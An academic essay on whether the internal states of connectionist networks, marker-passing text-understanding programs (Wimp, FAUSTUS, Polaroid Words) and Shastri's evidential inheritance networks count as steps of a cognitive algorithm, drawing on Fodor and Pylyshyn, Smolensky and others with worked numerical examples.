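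The comparison is slightly at odds with their claim that the two models compete. As long as an approximation holds, no experiment can favour the finer theory over the coarser one, so the models compete only where their predictions differ. In 1985 nobody could say where logogens fail as precisely as physicists can say where Newton's theory fails. Repetition effects were a candidate, but Broadbent had just suggested how a local model might account for them.

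### A unit for "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish cognition from its implementation differently than Broadbent does. For them, any level at which a system's states represent something in the world is a cognitive level. Connectionists assign meanings to their units or patterns, so most of their models count as theories of cognition rather than of its implementation. VOMIT would belong to a psychological theory simply because it stands for a word sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, however, that theories of this kind can't explain structured thought.

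Their simplest example compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second. The classical machine, which manipulates symbols as an ordinary computer does, writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Since P and Q can be any expressions, the same rule leads from "C and D" to C, and from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" to "A or B or C". The network needs another node and link for each of these inferences.

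On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression A, and the machine's operation depends on this. The node has no such part. Its label contains A, but the network would behave the same way if we changed the label.

Fodor and Pylyshyn think this matters because thought is systematic. We don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts share the same parts. A network with a separate node for each thought could easily have one and lack the other.

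Splitting the thought into units for people and their roles doesn't help much. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, and the active units are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six units would be active if the person believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific units, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary, would distinguish the two beliefs, but the network would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences.

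Fodor and Pylyshyn leave connectionists four options. They can keep unstructured representations and fail to explain why thought is systematic. They can adopt structured representations but connect them only by association, and fail to explain why one thought follows sensibly from another. They can offer networks as an account of how the brain implements a classical system. Or they can settle for explaining some mental processes, such as statistical inference. On this view, networks can explain thought in general only by implementing a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to implementation, but they warn that it may make networks no more relevant to psychology than biochemistry or quantum mechanics, which also describe what implements thought.

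The argument against the "A and B" node seems sound to me as an argument about people, but the node's activity could still be an algorithmic state. The network has a definite procedure, which is to look up what follows from each proposition it stores. The procedure's flaw is that people don't seem to reason by looking things up. A state can therefore be a step of an algorithm without having symbols as parts.

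The argument is also weaker against units for word senses than against units for whole propositions. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that people learn vocabulary one item at a time, as they would learn a phrase book, so someone can know "cat" and have no idea how to refer to deciduous conifers. Having a separate unit for each sense of "threw" therefore suits the way people learn vocabulary. Such a network has difficulty representing who threw what, especially when two people are throwing things.

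Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, accepts the objection to local units and adds that a network of them can't build "P and Q and R" out of structures it already has. But he thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn go too far when they extend the objection to distributed networks, and he cites networks of his own as counterexamples. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss one of these networks, which uses connectionist techniques to provide the stacks and other facilities of a conventional programming language, and count it as an implementation. They and Touretzky disagree more about how to classify such networks than about what the networks can do.

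### Between concepts and neurons

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejects the idea that a connectionist network must either implement a classical system or fail. He proposes a "subconceptual" level between the level of concepts and the level of neurons. Its units stand for features finer than those we have words for. For example, a network that learned to produce English past tenses represented the verb "go" as a pattern over many features of speech sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

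The theory is about intuitive processing, which for Smolensky includes perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance. It makes three claims:

- The state of the system is a list of activations, which change according to a numerical equation.
- Each concept has a distributed representation.
- A complete, formal and precise description of the process is generally feasible only in terms of the units, not in terms of concepts.

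Local networks don't fit this theory, and Smolensky explicitly rejects the idea of one unit per concept. Activation that spreads between such units may explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Conventional programs combine symbols that have simple meanings with complicated operations, but a network has only simple operations, so its units need more complicated meanings. PROPEL and VOMIT combine simple operations with simple meanings, and Smolensky considers such networks too weak for complex tasks.

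If there is no precise description in terms of concepts, there is no conceptual algorithm for the network to implement, only algorithms that it approximates. Like Rumelhart and McClelland, Smolensky compares the relationship to that between classical and quantum mechanics. (Conscious rule-following is an exception, where Smolensky expects the approximation to be close.)

Children's past tenses show how such an approximation might break down. A young child reliably says "went", later says "goed" or "wented", and eventually returns to "went". If the child had simply stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd to lose it, and we would have to suppose that some newer rule takes precedence. In the network, the connections that produce "went" work alongside those for all the other verbs it has learned. When the network learns many regular verbs, strong new connections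 favour "-ed", and the old ones can no longer produce "went" until further training adjusts them. A list of rules could record that "went" disappears, but we would presumably need the weights to predict when. This example depends on the model being right, though, and Fodor and Pylyshyn side with Prince and Pinker, who argue that it neither fits children's development closely nor gives a plausible account of what adults know.

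Smolensky also rejects the argument that nothing is at stake because networks and conventional computers can simulate each other. When a computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights rather than words or classes, so the program isn't a theory of the task in terms of concepts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that fine-grained features are still representations, so Smolensky's theory is still a cognitive theory, just one with finer-grained representations. I think this is correct but doesn't weaken the theory much, since Smolensky wanted a cognitive theory. A more serious weakness is that he only conjectures that no exact conceptual description exists. He sets out to formulate this hypothesis, not to defend it, and in 1988 he expected a substantial test to be at least a decade away. Failing to find an exact description is weak evidence that none exists,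 because so many functions from activations to coarser states remain untried.

### Following a rule without containing it

Touretzky divides connectionists into three schools, following Pinker and Prince. Implementational connectionists study how networks could carry out classical symbol processing. Eliminative connectionists deny that symbolic descriptions are valid. Revisionists expect networks to change our understanding of symbol processing without making us give it up. Touretzky puts Smolensky among the eliminative connectionists, but the label fits badly, because Smolensky holds that symbolic descriptions are good approximations in some situations and tries to explain why.

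Touretzky calls local networks "symbolic-level connectionism" because each symbol corresponds to a particular unit. Derthick and Plaut had reached a similar view in 1986. In a symbolic account, formal elements must map directly onto what they mean, and local networks meet this requirement because each unit has its own meaning. In a distributed network, only a whole pattern has such a meaning. Touretzky attributes to Smolensky and to Derthick and Plaut the argument that we therefore can't read the connections between single units in a distributed network as symbolic rules.

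But a system can follow a symbolic rule exactly without containing the rule. Touretzky's example is a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room is colder than the setting. Nothing inside it represents or consults this rule, yet the rule predicts what the thermostat does. A single connectionist unit can do the same job. Suppose it receives the setting with a weight of 1 and the room temperature with a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0. If the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the total input is 20 − 18 = 2, and the unit comes on. If the room is at 21, the total is −1, and the unit stays off.

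Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about classical machines. Engineers can wire in the whole program, and only the data it works on have to be symbols. So when connectionists observe that a network has no explicit rules and keeps all its knowledge in the weights, this doesn't count against the view that it implements a symbolic algorithm.

The thermostat is an easy case because it has no intermediate steps, so the rule and the unit only need to match in output. For longer tasks, Touretzky explains why one might not expect an exact symbolic description. The transistors in a computer implement a set of instructions because engineers designed them to, whereas a learning procedure only adjusts weights to reduce errors. Touretzky nevertheless thinks that language and thought may be demanding enough to impose a symbolic level on any network that masters them. I am less sure, because a demanding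 task determines what answers the network must give and may rule out crude methods such as storing every answer, but many different algorithms might still succeed.

### Whether implementation matters to psychology

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. We can specify a program without mentioning the machine that will run it, but it doesn't follow that we can find out which program the mind runs while ignoring the machine.

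Speed is their clearest example. By a common estimate, a mental process that takes less than a second can have at most about 100 steps in a row. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. This method needs a million rounds to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, but most people can do the sum in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the firing of neurons may not be the right thing to count. But as Chater and Oaksford note, the limit would be severe even if it were ten or a hundred times higher. A limit of 10,000 steps would still exclude this method of adding.

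In this case a fact about the hardware helps us choose between algorithms, but it doesn't make any hardware state a step of the algorithm. Some of their other examples challenge the distinction more. Spreading a memory over many physical locations doesn't by itself protect it, because damage to an arbitrary code can destroy the whole item. If things with similar meanings have similar patterns, a damaged pattern may turn into the pattern for something related, and the system may produce "apricot" instead of another fruit. We can explain this mistake only if we know how the patterns overlap.

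Everyday reasoning raises a similar problem. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine may infer that he is going to buy his morning paper, but not if it's Christmas Day, or a mugger has attacked him, or he is already reading *The Times*. A system of explicit rules has to provide for a list of such exceptions that has no obvious end. Chater and Oaksford point out that a distributed network makes some default inferences without needing a rule for each. For example, a network that has learned that chimpanzees like onions will infer that gorillas like them too, unless it has learned otherwise.

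Fodor and Pylyshyn answer examples like these by saying that a classical system could apply a rule to some degree, depending on how nearly its conditions are met, and that what happens then might depend on the implementation. Chater and Oaksford reply that this concedes the point, because if the implementation helps determine which rule applies, the rules alone don't explain the behaviour.

I would say the example shows that the symbolic algorithm was incomplete, so we don't need to say that an algorithm depends on something outside itself. A description that treats "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" as unrelated symbols leaves out the similarity that determines the next inference. We can add a measure of similarity to that description or use the more detailed description in terms of patterns, and either way the similarity becomes part of the algorithm. Chater and Oaksford are cautious about how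 much networks had achieved by 1990, and describe the models that break with autonomy as embryonic.

### What behaviour can still show

Much of this debate assumed that networks couldn't match people's ability to combine ideas. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks now do many of the things that psychologists used to take as evidence for symbolic algorithms. Even GPT-2, an early language model, produced sentences whose structure matched no sentence in its training data about 67% of the time. Other researchers have trained networks on a long series of small problems that each require combining familiar pieces in a new way. These networks reproduce the variety in people's answers, including their departures from strict rules, better than purely symbolic models do.

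These results show that we can't infer a symbolic algorithm from systematic behaviour alone, in people or in machines, but they don't rule one out. A network that behaves systematically may have learned to implement a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma would predict, or only to approximate one, as Smolensky would expect. Griffiths and colleagues leave both possibilities open and suspect that the answer is somewhere between them.

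They do suggest settling the old dispute by keeping symbols at Marr's computational level and using networks to explain the algorithm. One reason they give is that modern networks learn from text, computer code and mathematics, which all come from symbolic systems, so those systems help describe what the networks are trained to compute. I find this reasonable as a description of the task, but we can't use it to decide whether a state such as VOMIT's lead is a step, because an explanation at the computational level doesn't include steps.

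Behaviour can still count against particular algorithms. Both people and language models judge the validity of arguments less well when their knowledge of the world interferes. A procedure that used only the form of an argument, and always ran correctly, would not make these errors. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing error patterns, reaction times, uncertainty and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy.

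However, a system may fail at a task even if it has the right procedure. Most people can't follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and some connectionists concluded that people don't have a general procedure for sentences inside sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people may have the procedure but run out of memory, noting that performance often improves when people get more time or a pencil and paper. Griffiths and colleagues observe that a similar explanation may apply to networks that fail on long inputs. That explanation can be tested to some extent. If more time or memory repairs the failure, the system probably had the procedure all along, and if it doesn't, the case for a different algorithm is stronger.

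Differences in learning are harder to use as evidence. Large language models train on trillions of words, whereas people learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million. This is good evidence that the two learn in different ways, but they might still use the same steps to understand a sentence after learning. To find out, Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to study the networks' internal representations directly, including by altering them and observing the effects, which is seldom practical in people.

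## Marker-passing models and the status of their markers

Marker-passing programs are far easier to inspect than trained networks or people, because their designers decide what each marker means and the programs can print a record of the markers they place. But it isn't obvious which of the recorded events are steps in understanding a text and which are only part of the method for searching the network.

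Most of these programs look for connections that a text leaves out. A reader of "Jack went to the supermarket" infers that Jack is going to shop there, though the sentence doesn't mention shopping. Charniak's *A Neat Theory of Marker Passing* (1986) describes a program, Wimp, that makes the same inference.

### Finding a path and checking it

Wimp's network has nodes for general concepts and for the particular things in the text. The search goes as follows:

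1. Wimp puts a tag on the node for Jack's act of going, then on that node's neighbours, then on their neighbours. Each tag records where the sweep began and which link it arrived by.
2. Wimp starts a second sweep from the supermarket in the sentence.
3. If a sweep reaches a node that already has a tag from another starting point, Wimp records a meeting.
4. Wimp follows the tags back from the meeting to both starting points and joins the two halves. Here the path runs from going to shopping, then to supermarket shopping, then to the supermarket.
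5. A separate process, the path checker, accepts or rejects the path.

Without a limit, the tags would eventually cover the whole network. Each sweep therefore starts with a strength, which Charniak calls "zorch". The program divides this strength by the number of links at each node the sweep leaves. The supermarket's tag starts at 75 and drops to 15 on leaving the general concept "supermarket", which has five links. A tag stops spreading when its strength falls below 1. Old tags also fade as the program starts new sweeps.

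The path checker treats a path as the outline of a proof that the text would mention the things at its two ends. The proof here assumes that a supermarket shopping trip is taking place, that Jack's going is part of it, and that this supermarket is the store. In the simplest version of Charniak's rule, the assumptions must correctly predict at least as many facts about the text as there are assumptions. These three assumptions predict three facts, that Jack is going somewhere, that there is a supermarket, and that the supermarket is where he is going, so the path passes. "Jack got a rope" is harder, because Jack might want to jump rope or hang up laundry. The two explanations predict the same facts from different assumptions, so Wimp accepts only the better one, or neither if they tie.

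### What a tag can record

Marker passing goes back to Ross Quillian's Teachable Language Comprehender of 1969. Norvig (1989) explains in *Marker Passing as a Weak Method for Text Inferencing* that Quillian's program could work out from "lawyer for the client" that the client employs the lawyer. But it searched using only the words "lawyer" and "client", and used the grammar afterwards to discard some of the results. Quillian admitted that it couldn't handle phrases like "enemy of the lawyer", which don't imply employment.

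Searching a large network one node at a time is slow. To speed this up, Scott Fahlman designed NETL, in which every node and link would be a small processor and an ordinary computer would send them all commands. *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge* describes tests of the design on a simulator. In the book version, *NETL* (1979), each node can store a dozen or so single-bit markers. To find an animal that is also a means of transport, the controlling computer could spread one marker to every kind of animal and another to every kind of transport, then find the nodes that have both, such as "horse". The bits don't record the route they took, so this search finds the nodes but not the paths to them. Charniak's tags do record the route, which is why Wimp can pass a path on for checking.

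### A bicycle changes hands

Norvig's program, FAUSTUS, has no tag strengths. Instead, each tag keeps track of the types of link it has followed, and it stops when no further link could complete a useful pattern. Some pairs of patterns, when they meet, suggest one of six classes of inference:

- **Elaboration:** one thing in the text fills a role in another, as a net can be the instrument of catching fish.
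- **Double elaboration:** the program infers something new that fills roles in two things. From a fishing village on an island, it infers a body of water where the fishing takes place and which surrounds the island.
- **Reference:** two expressions refer to the same thing.
- **Concretion:** something belongs to a more specific kind, as cutting grass is probably mowing a lawn.
- **Relation concretion:** a vague relation has a more specific meaning, as "with a fork" names an instrument.
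- **View application:** one thing counts as another, as when a baseball team that "killed" its opponents beat them badly.

Norvig traces the program through a three-sentence text: "Bill had a bicycle. John wanted it. He gave it to him." FAUSTUS receives each sentence already translated into network form. After the first sentence, it has tagged 195 of its roughly 1,000 concepts and found 91 meetings, but none suggests an inference.

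The second sentence produces 108 more meetings and two suggestions. FAUSTUS accepts the suggestion that "it" refers to the bicycle. It rejects the suggestion that Bill's having the bicycle is the outcome of John's wanting it, because the outcome would have to be John's having it.

The third sentence produces only 34 new meetings but nine suggestions. For one of these, a tag passes from the giving in the text to the general concept "giving", then to its precondition, then to the kind of situation that can fill that role (the giver having the thing given), and finally to the more general concept "having". Another tag goes straight from Bill's having the bicycle to "having", where the two meet. The first tag has followed links from an instance to its concept, to a role, to the constraint on that role, and to a broader class. The second has gone only from an instance to its concept. When tags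 with these histories meet, FAUSTUS suggests an elaboration, in this case that Bill's having the bicycle was a precondition of the giving. The same link types would lead to the same class of inference in a story about fishing.

FAUSTUS accepts this suggestion and three others that have no competitors: that "it" is again the bicycle, that the giving happened because John wanted the bicycle, and that John has the bicycle as a result. The program rejects the suggestion that Bill's having the bicycle resulted from the giving, since Bill had it beforehand. It identifies "he" and "him" only after these steps. The giver must have had the bicycle, so "he" is Bill, and the person who ends up with it is John, so "him" is John.

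### Words that narrow their own senses

*Resolving lexical ambiguity computationally with spreading activation and Polaroid Words* (Hirst, 1988) uses tags for a more limited job. Each word has its own process, which starts with all the word's senses and removes those that don't fit. Hirst compares this to a Polaroid photograph developing. A process can access the remaining senses of certain related words, but nothing else about those words. Meanwhile, a marker passer sends tags from every sense of the main words, usually up to five links away, and returns any paths it finds.

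In "the slug would operate the vending machine", "slug" could mean an animal, a bullet, a shot of liquor or a stamped piece of metal, and "operate" could mean making something work or performing surgery. A further process works out the role of the subject. No sense of "slug", including the animal, can be an agent, so the subject must be either an instrument or the thing acted on. Only the "making something work" sense of "operate" allows this, which rules out surgery. The grammatical object, the vending machine, then takes the role of thing acted on, which leaves the slug as the instrument.

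Only the last phrase settles which kind of slug it is, because the marker passer finds a path from "vending machine" to "coin" to "metal stamping". "Slug" is therefore taken to mean the piece of metal.

Paths can also lead to the wrong sense of a word. In "The astronomer married the star", a strong path links "astronomer" to the star in the sky. The process for "star" selects that sense without checking what "married" requires. Hirst cites experiments in which people often made the same mistake.

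### How many paths survive

Hirst calls marker passing "blind and mindless", and most of the paths it finds are useless. Hirst and Charniak (1982) proposed a checker to remove paths that were "uninteresting or silly". In Wimp, an average call to the marker passer returned about 40 paths, and a quick check removed half of them. Many of the removed paths connected two things only through a shared category, as "boy" and "dog" meet at "animal". About 2 of the remaining 20 were good. Wimp's network had only about 75 nodes, and Charniak worried that the proportion of good paths would be lower in a larger one.

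In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition* (2013, first published in 1991), Carroll and Charniak replaced zorch with a value based on probabilities. If one shopping trip in ten is to a supermarket, a tag's value is multiplied by 0.1 when it moves from "shopping" down to "supermarket shopping", and stays the same when it moves up. The value is an upper limit on how well the path could explain the text, and the sweep stops when the value gets too low. They tested this in Wimp3, a later story-reading program, on 25 short stories used for tuning and 25 kept for evaluation.

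| | Found | Left after early filters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimp, average call | 40 paths | 20 | 2 |
| FAUSTUS, bicycle text | 233 meetings | 11 | 7 |
| Wimp3, tuning stories | 985 paths | 115 | 78 |
| Wimp3, evaluation stories | 747 paths | 109 | 64 |

Carroll and Charniak compare the earlier figure of about 10% good paths with 68% and 59% of the paths left after the early filters in Wimp3. But Wimp3 accepted only 8% and 9% of all the paths its marker passer returned, even though the marker passer had already removed malformed and improbable ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from the filters that followed the search. These filters were useful because the final evaluation took about 90% of the program's running time.

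An accepted path may still be wrong. Given "The president discussed Nicaragua. He talked for an hour", FAUSTUS inferred that the president governed Nicaragua. Norvig had the American president in mind, but nothing in the program's knowledge base ruled out a Nicaraguan one.

### Are tags steps?

There is a good case for saying yes. A tag is a symbol with a definite meaning. If a tag from "supermarket" is at "supermarket shopping", the network contains a route between them, and the tags record that route. If someone deleted the tag before the other sweep arrived, the two sweeps would not meet, and Wimp would not find the path or conclude that Jack is shopping. The word recorder discussed earlier had no separate state that could be altered in this way.

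Tags also affect how much work the search takes. Suppose every node has five onward links and the path is six links long. A sweep from one end could place up to 5⁶ = 15,625 tags at the sixth link, while two sweeps that meet in the middle place at most 2 × 5³ = 250 tags at their third links. The two methods could return the same path and still fail Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence.

However, a state can be a symbol without being a step of the algorithm we are interested in. The temporary variable in the sorting example also held a symbol, but Falkovich's algorithm had no such state. Norvig similarly says that FAUSTUS's six classes of inference are "part of the theory", but that the choice of link patterns for each half of a path is "solely an implementation decision". Norvig adds that any search method could replace marker passing if it found the same kinds of inference, and points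 out that Richard Alterman's program NEXUS found similar connections with an ordinary breadth-first search. Charniak also says that a path's meaning doesn't depend on how the program found it.

The disagreement depends on whether we can fully describe the search without mentioning tags. For FAUSTUS we mostly can, because the network, the text and the permitted patterns determine which connections it will find, and it doesn't matter which of two neighbouring nodes gets its tag first. One complication is that Norvig ran the program on sample texts to see which concepts collected the most tags, and FAUSTUS doesn't draw certain inferences when tags meet at those concepts. But another search method could use the same list of concepts once it exists.

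For Wimp, "find a connecting path" is too simple a description. Wimp can miss a path because it goes through a node with too many links, or because the earlier tags have faded. So the description only approximates what Wimp does, and we need to add the limits. Charniak gives a formula for the strength of a whole path when no tags have faded:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{z^2}{b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n}$$

Here $z$ is the starting strength of each sweep, and each $b$ is the number of links at a node along the path. The formula doesn't include tags, so a program without tags could still rank paths this way. The strength rule belongs in the algorithm because it affects which paths reach the checker, but the individual tags can remain part of the implementation.

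Which of NETL's states belong to the controlling program depends on which operations are treated as basic. If the controlling computer can issue "spread this marker to every kind of animal" as a single command, the resulting set of marked nodes is a state of the program, and the order in which the nodes were marked is not. But the command takes longer when the chains of links are longer, so explaining the timing also requires counting the rounds of spreading.

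Tags have a stronger claim in a model of how people read. Hirst treats a tagged concept as equivalent to a primed meaning, one that a person can use more quickly because something related has just come up. Hirst's tags stay until the end of the sentence, but in people an unsuitable meaning loses its effect much sooner. Hirst counts this as a fault in the model, which makes sense only if the tags are meant to correspond to something in the reader. Hirst also suggests a change to account for sentences like the one about the farmer and the straw. The process for a new word would first check whether any of the word's senses already had a tag and, if so, choose that sense at once. It would then be using the tag directly as a step in choosing a sense.

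### Meetings, paths and conclusions

The place where two sweeps meet usually depends on how the search happens to run. If both sweeps get far enough, they could meet at "shopping" or at "supermarket shopping", and the path would be the same. Charniak's formula gives the path the same strength in either case, since it uses only the nodes along the path. Carroll and Charniak state that their probability value is also the same wherever one splits the path. So the meeting place looks implementational in Wimp and Wimp3.

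Some marker meetings in FAUSTUS are algorithmic. In the story about the village, markers from the fishing and the island meet at "body of water", and the program infers that there is a body of water. In a double elaboration, the meeting place determines what kind of thing the program adds to the story. This kind of meeting is algorithmic because a different search method would have to identify the same concept in some other way. The other 222 meetings in the bicycle text yielded no suggestions and were only by-products of the search.

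Paths have a better claim than tags to being algorithmic states in all the programs that build them, because the next process works on the paths. The mistake about the astronomer illustrates this. Any program that found the path to the star in the sky and accepted it before looking at "married" would make the same mistake, with or without tags. The mistake is therefore evidence about how the program uses paths, but only weak evidence about how it finds them.

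Rejected paths can be steps too. FAUSTUS tests whether Bill's having the bicycle resulted from the giving, and rejects this suggestion because the events are in the wrong order. The suggestion fits the word "hypothesis" better than VOMIT's lead over PROPEL does, because it has a definite content and the program tests it and rejects it for an identifiable reason.

An accepted inference is normally part of the output, so any weakly equivalent program would have to produce it. It counts as a step in the algorithm because it affects later decisions. FAUSTUS uses the precondition of the giving to decide that "he" is Bill, and it never retracts an accepted inference. Another program might resolve the pronouns first and reach the same seven conclusions in a different order. The two programs would produce the same output but follow different algorithms, even if both used tags to find their paths.

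### Similar inferences from learned features

If tags are only a way of searching, a mechanism without tags could perhaps implement the same algorithm. Hendler's experiment is a useful test case. It used microfeatures, the features that a network's hidden units (those between input and output) come to respond to during training. People usually have no names for these features.

Hendler first trained a network with three hidden units to recognise eight patterns, with one output unit for each. To measure how strongly output 1 supports output 2, Hendler started an activation of 1 at output 1 and let it spread to the hidden units and back out to output 2. The activation is divided by three on the way in and by eight on the way out, and multiplied by the weight of each connection it crosses. The weights between the hidden units and output 1 were −4.98, 4.40 and −2.82, and those for output 2 were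 −6.99, −4.99 and −2.23. The support is therefore:

$$\frac{(-4.98)(-6.99) + (4.40)(-4.99) + (-2.82)(-2.23)}{3 \times 8} \approx 0.80$$

The input patterns for these two outputs agree in four places out of six. For outputs 1 and 8, whose patterns disagree everywhere, the result is −2.3.

Hendler then trained a network on four sentences in which John or Bob throws a ball or throws a fight (loses it on purpose). Its outputs stood for the words, senses and roles in a local network that Cottrell had wired by hand. Hendler calculated a connection strength for each pair of outputs by the same method and put these strengths into a simulated local network. In this network, "John threw the fight" raised the activation of the losing sense and lowered that of the propelling sense, while "John threw the ball" favoured the propelling sense. Cottrell's network gave the same readings.

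Two of the mechanisms here share an algorithm in a strict sense. Each calculated connection replaces a trip to the hidden units and back. If activations simply add up, one round of spreading through the microfeatures has the same effect on the other named units as one step in the simulated local network. In Foster's terms, this combines two adjacent states and drops the hidden activations, which are implementational relative to the shorter description. The two match, as expected, because Hendler derived one network from the other, much as a compiler would.

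The comparison with Cottrell's own network is weaker. Matching readings of a few sentences show only weak equivalence on those sentences. Hendler's network had also been trained on them, so a lookup table could have given the same readings.

Marker passing is even further from a local connectionist network. A marker passer could interpret "John threw the fight" by finding a path from "fight" to the losing sense, and we could describe both it and the network as ending in the state "losing sense chosen". But the network's activation leaves no path for a checker to examine. Activation can also be negative and count against a sense, which a tag can't do. Any description that covered both systems would have to leave out the paths, and would then capture little of the marker passer's method beyond its answer. By contrast, FAUSTUS could use a different search method and still go through every state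 relevant to Norvig's theory, as long as it passed the same suggestions to the same evaluator.

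## Networks that reason over hierarchies of classes

People can infer that a canary has skin without being told, because canaries are birds, birds are animals and animals have skin. Researchers call this inheritance, because a thing takes on the properties of the classes it belongs to. The simplest way to program it is to store each fact once, with the most general class it applies to, and have the program search upward from class to class until it finds the fact. Such a program goes through an obvious series of steps, from canary to bird to animal.

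In *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969), Allan Collins and Ross Quillian tested whether people go through the same steps by timing them as they judged sentences true or false. "A canary can sing" should require no climbing, "a canary can fly" one level, and "a canary has skin" two. The average time rose from about 1.3 seconds to nearly 1.5, or roughly 75 milliseconds per level. The extra time seems to reflect extra steps, so this is the kind of timing evidence Pylyshyn had in mind.

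Later experiments weakened the case. Carol Conrad pointed out in 1972 that people describing a canary are also much more likely to mention singing than skin. Once Conrad took account of how often people mention each property, the level made little difference to how quickly they responded. In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a mammal, although "mammal" is the nearer class. People also confirm typical members of a class faster than atypical ones. They are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and counting levels can't explain this because both are one level below "bird".

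These findings rule out only a climb in which every level takes the same time. Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replied in 1975 with a theory in which links differ in strength and a direct link can run from "dog" to "animal". But a theory with an adjustable strength for every link can fit almost any pattern of times, so we can no longer use the times to infer which classes someone's reasoning passed through.

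### When two classes disagree

Climbing the hierarchy also causes problems when a thing belongs to classes with conflicting properties. Suppose Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican, and most Quakers are pacifists but most Republicans are not. Shastri (1987), in *A Connectionist Encoding of Semantic Networks*, objects that earlier methods either give an arbitrary answer or just report an ambiguity. In NETL, the marker-passing design, the answer could even depend on which marker arrived first.

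In *Evidential Inference in Activation Networks*, Feldman and Shastri (1984) proposed treating each link as evidence, with a weight for its strength. A network can then represent both "most swans are white" and "Giselle is a black swan", as long as the weight from "swan" to "white" is less than 1. When the unit for apples becomes active, the most common apple colour gets the most activation, so the network in effect produces a typical apple. A robin activates the unit for birds more strongly than a penguin does, because more of its features are typical of birds. The model can therefore represent typicality, but this doesn't establish that stronger matches are also faster.

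Shastri and Feldman (1985), in *Evidential Reasoning in Semantic Networks*, derived a rule for combining the evidence from the principle of maximum entropy, which is roughly to assume as little as possible beyond the known facts. Shastri's 1987 network applies the rule with five kinds of unit:

- Concept units stand for individuals, classes and values, such as DICK, QUAKER and PACIFIST.
- Property units stand for the aspect in question, such as "has-belief".
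- Binder units connect a concept, a property and a value. One of them connects QUAKER, "has-belief" and PACIFIST.
- Relay units control whether activation can travel up or down the hierarchy.
- Two enable units, INHERIT and RECOGNIZE, set the type of question. A recognition question goes from properties to a concept, as in "Which of these people is most likely to be a pacifist?"

Shastri (1989), in *The Relevance of Connectionism to AI*, uses the example of a red square to explain why binders are needed. If the unit for the object had direct links to "red" and "square", activating that unit would always activate both, and nobody could ask about the object's colour alone. An ordinary semantic network labels its links, and a separate program reads the labels and follows the right one. Connectionist units can pass on only a number, so the network needs a binder to pick out the colour. The binder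 becomes active only when the object and the property "has-color" are active together, and then it activates "red".

### Is Dick a pacifist?

To ask about Dick, another part of the system activates DICK, "has-belief" and INHERIT. If the network has a stored fact about Dick's own beliefs, PACIFIST or NON-PACIFIST becomes active within three time steps. Otherwise the upward links open, and activation spreads from DICK to QUAKER and REPUBLICAN, and from there to PERSON. It also spreads down to the two answers from BELIEF, the general concept above them. According to Shastri, the activation of PACIFIST is then:

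$$\frac{\#\text{QUAKER[pacifist]} \times \#\text{REPUBLICAN[pacifist]}}{\#\text{BELIEF} \times \#\text{PERSON[pacifist]}}$$

Here #QUAKER[pacifist] is the number of known Quakers who are pacifists, and the other terms work in the same way. The formula for NON-PACIFIST has "non-pacifist" in place of "pacifist". Since #BELIEF is the same in both, we can ignore it when comparing them. Take these invented counts for 1,000 people:

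| | Pacifist | Non-pacifist |
|---|---|---|
| All persons | 200 | 800 |
| Quakers | 40 | 10 |
| Republicans | 40 | 320 |

An estimated 40 × 40 / 200 = 8 Quaker Republicans are pacifists and 10 × 320 / 800 = 4 are not, so Dick is twice as likely to be a pacifist as not. The first estimate uses the fact that a fifth of all pacifists are Republicans, so about a fifth of the 40 pacifist Quakers should be Republicans too. This assumes that, among pacifists, Quakers are as likely as anyone else to be Republicans.

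Learning that Dick is a Quaker changes the odds that he is a pacifist much more than learning that he is a Republican. Of all the people in the example, 80% are non-pacifists, and the figure for Republicans is only slightly higher, at 89%. Among Quakers, by contrast, 80% are pacifists. A program that followed the stronger generalisation, the one about Republicans, would get the opposite answer.

The network reaches this conclusion by multiplying fractions. The binder for pacifist Quakers sends 40/200, or 0.2, to the binder for pacifist persons, and the binder for pacifist Republicans also sends 0.2. The binder for pacifist persons multiplies them to get 0.04. The corresponding product for non-pacifists is 10/800 × 320/800 = 0.005. PACIFIST and NON-PACIFIST then multiply these products by the overall shares of the two beliefs, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.008 and 0.004.

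In Shastri's simulation, which used different counts, pacifism also came out ahead for Dick, by 1.00 to 0.66. Non-pacifism came out ahead for Rick, a Mormon Republican, by 1.00 to 0.39, and narrowly for Pat, a Mormon Democrat, by 1.00 to 0.89.

The same multiplication handles exceptions. Most molluscs have shells, most cephalopods don't, and all nautiluses, which are cephalopods, do. One binder passes up the fraction of shelled cephalopods that are nautiluses, and the next multiplies it by the fraction of shelled molluscs that are cephalopods. The number of shelled cephalopods cancels out, so the general fact about cephalopods does not affect the answer for a nautilus. In the simulation, the support for "shell" against "skin" was 1.00 to 0.43 for molluscs, 0.25 to 1.00 for cephalopods and 1.00 to 0.00 for nautiluses.

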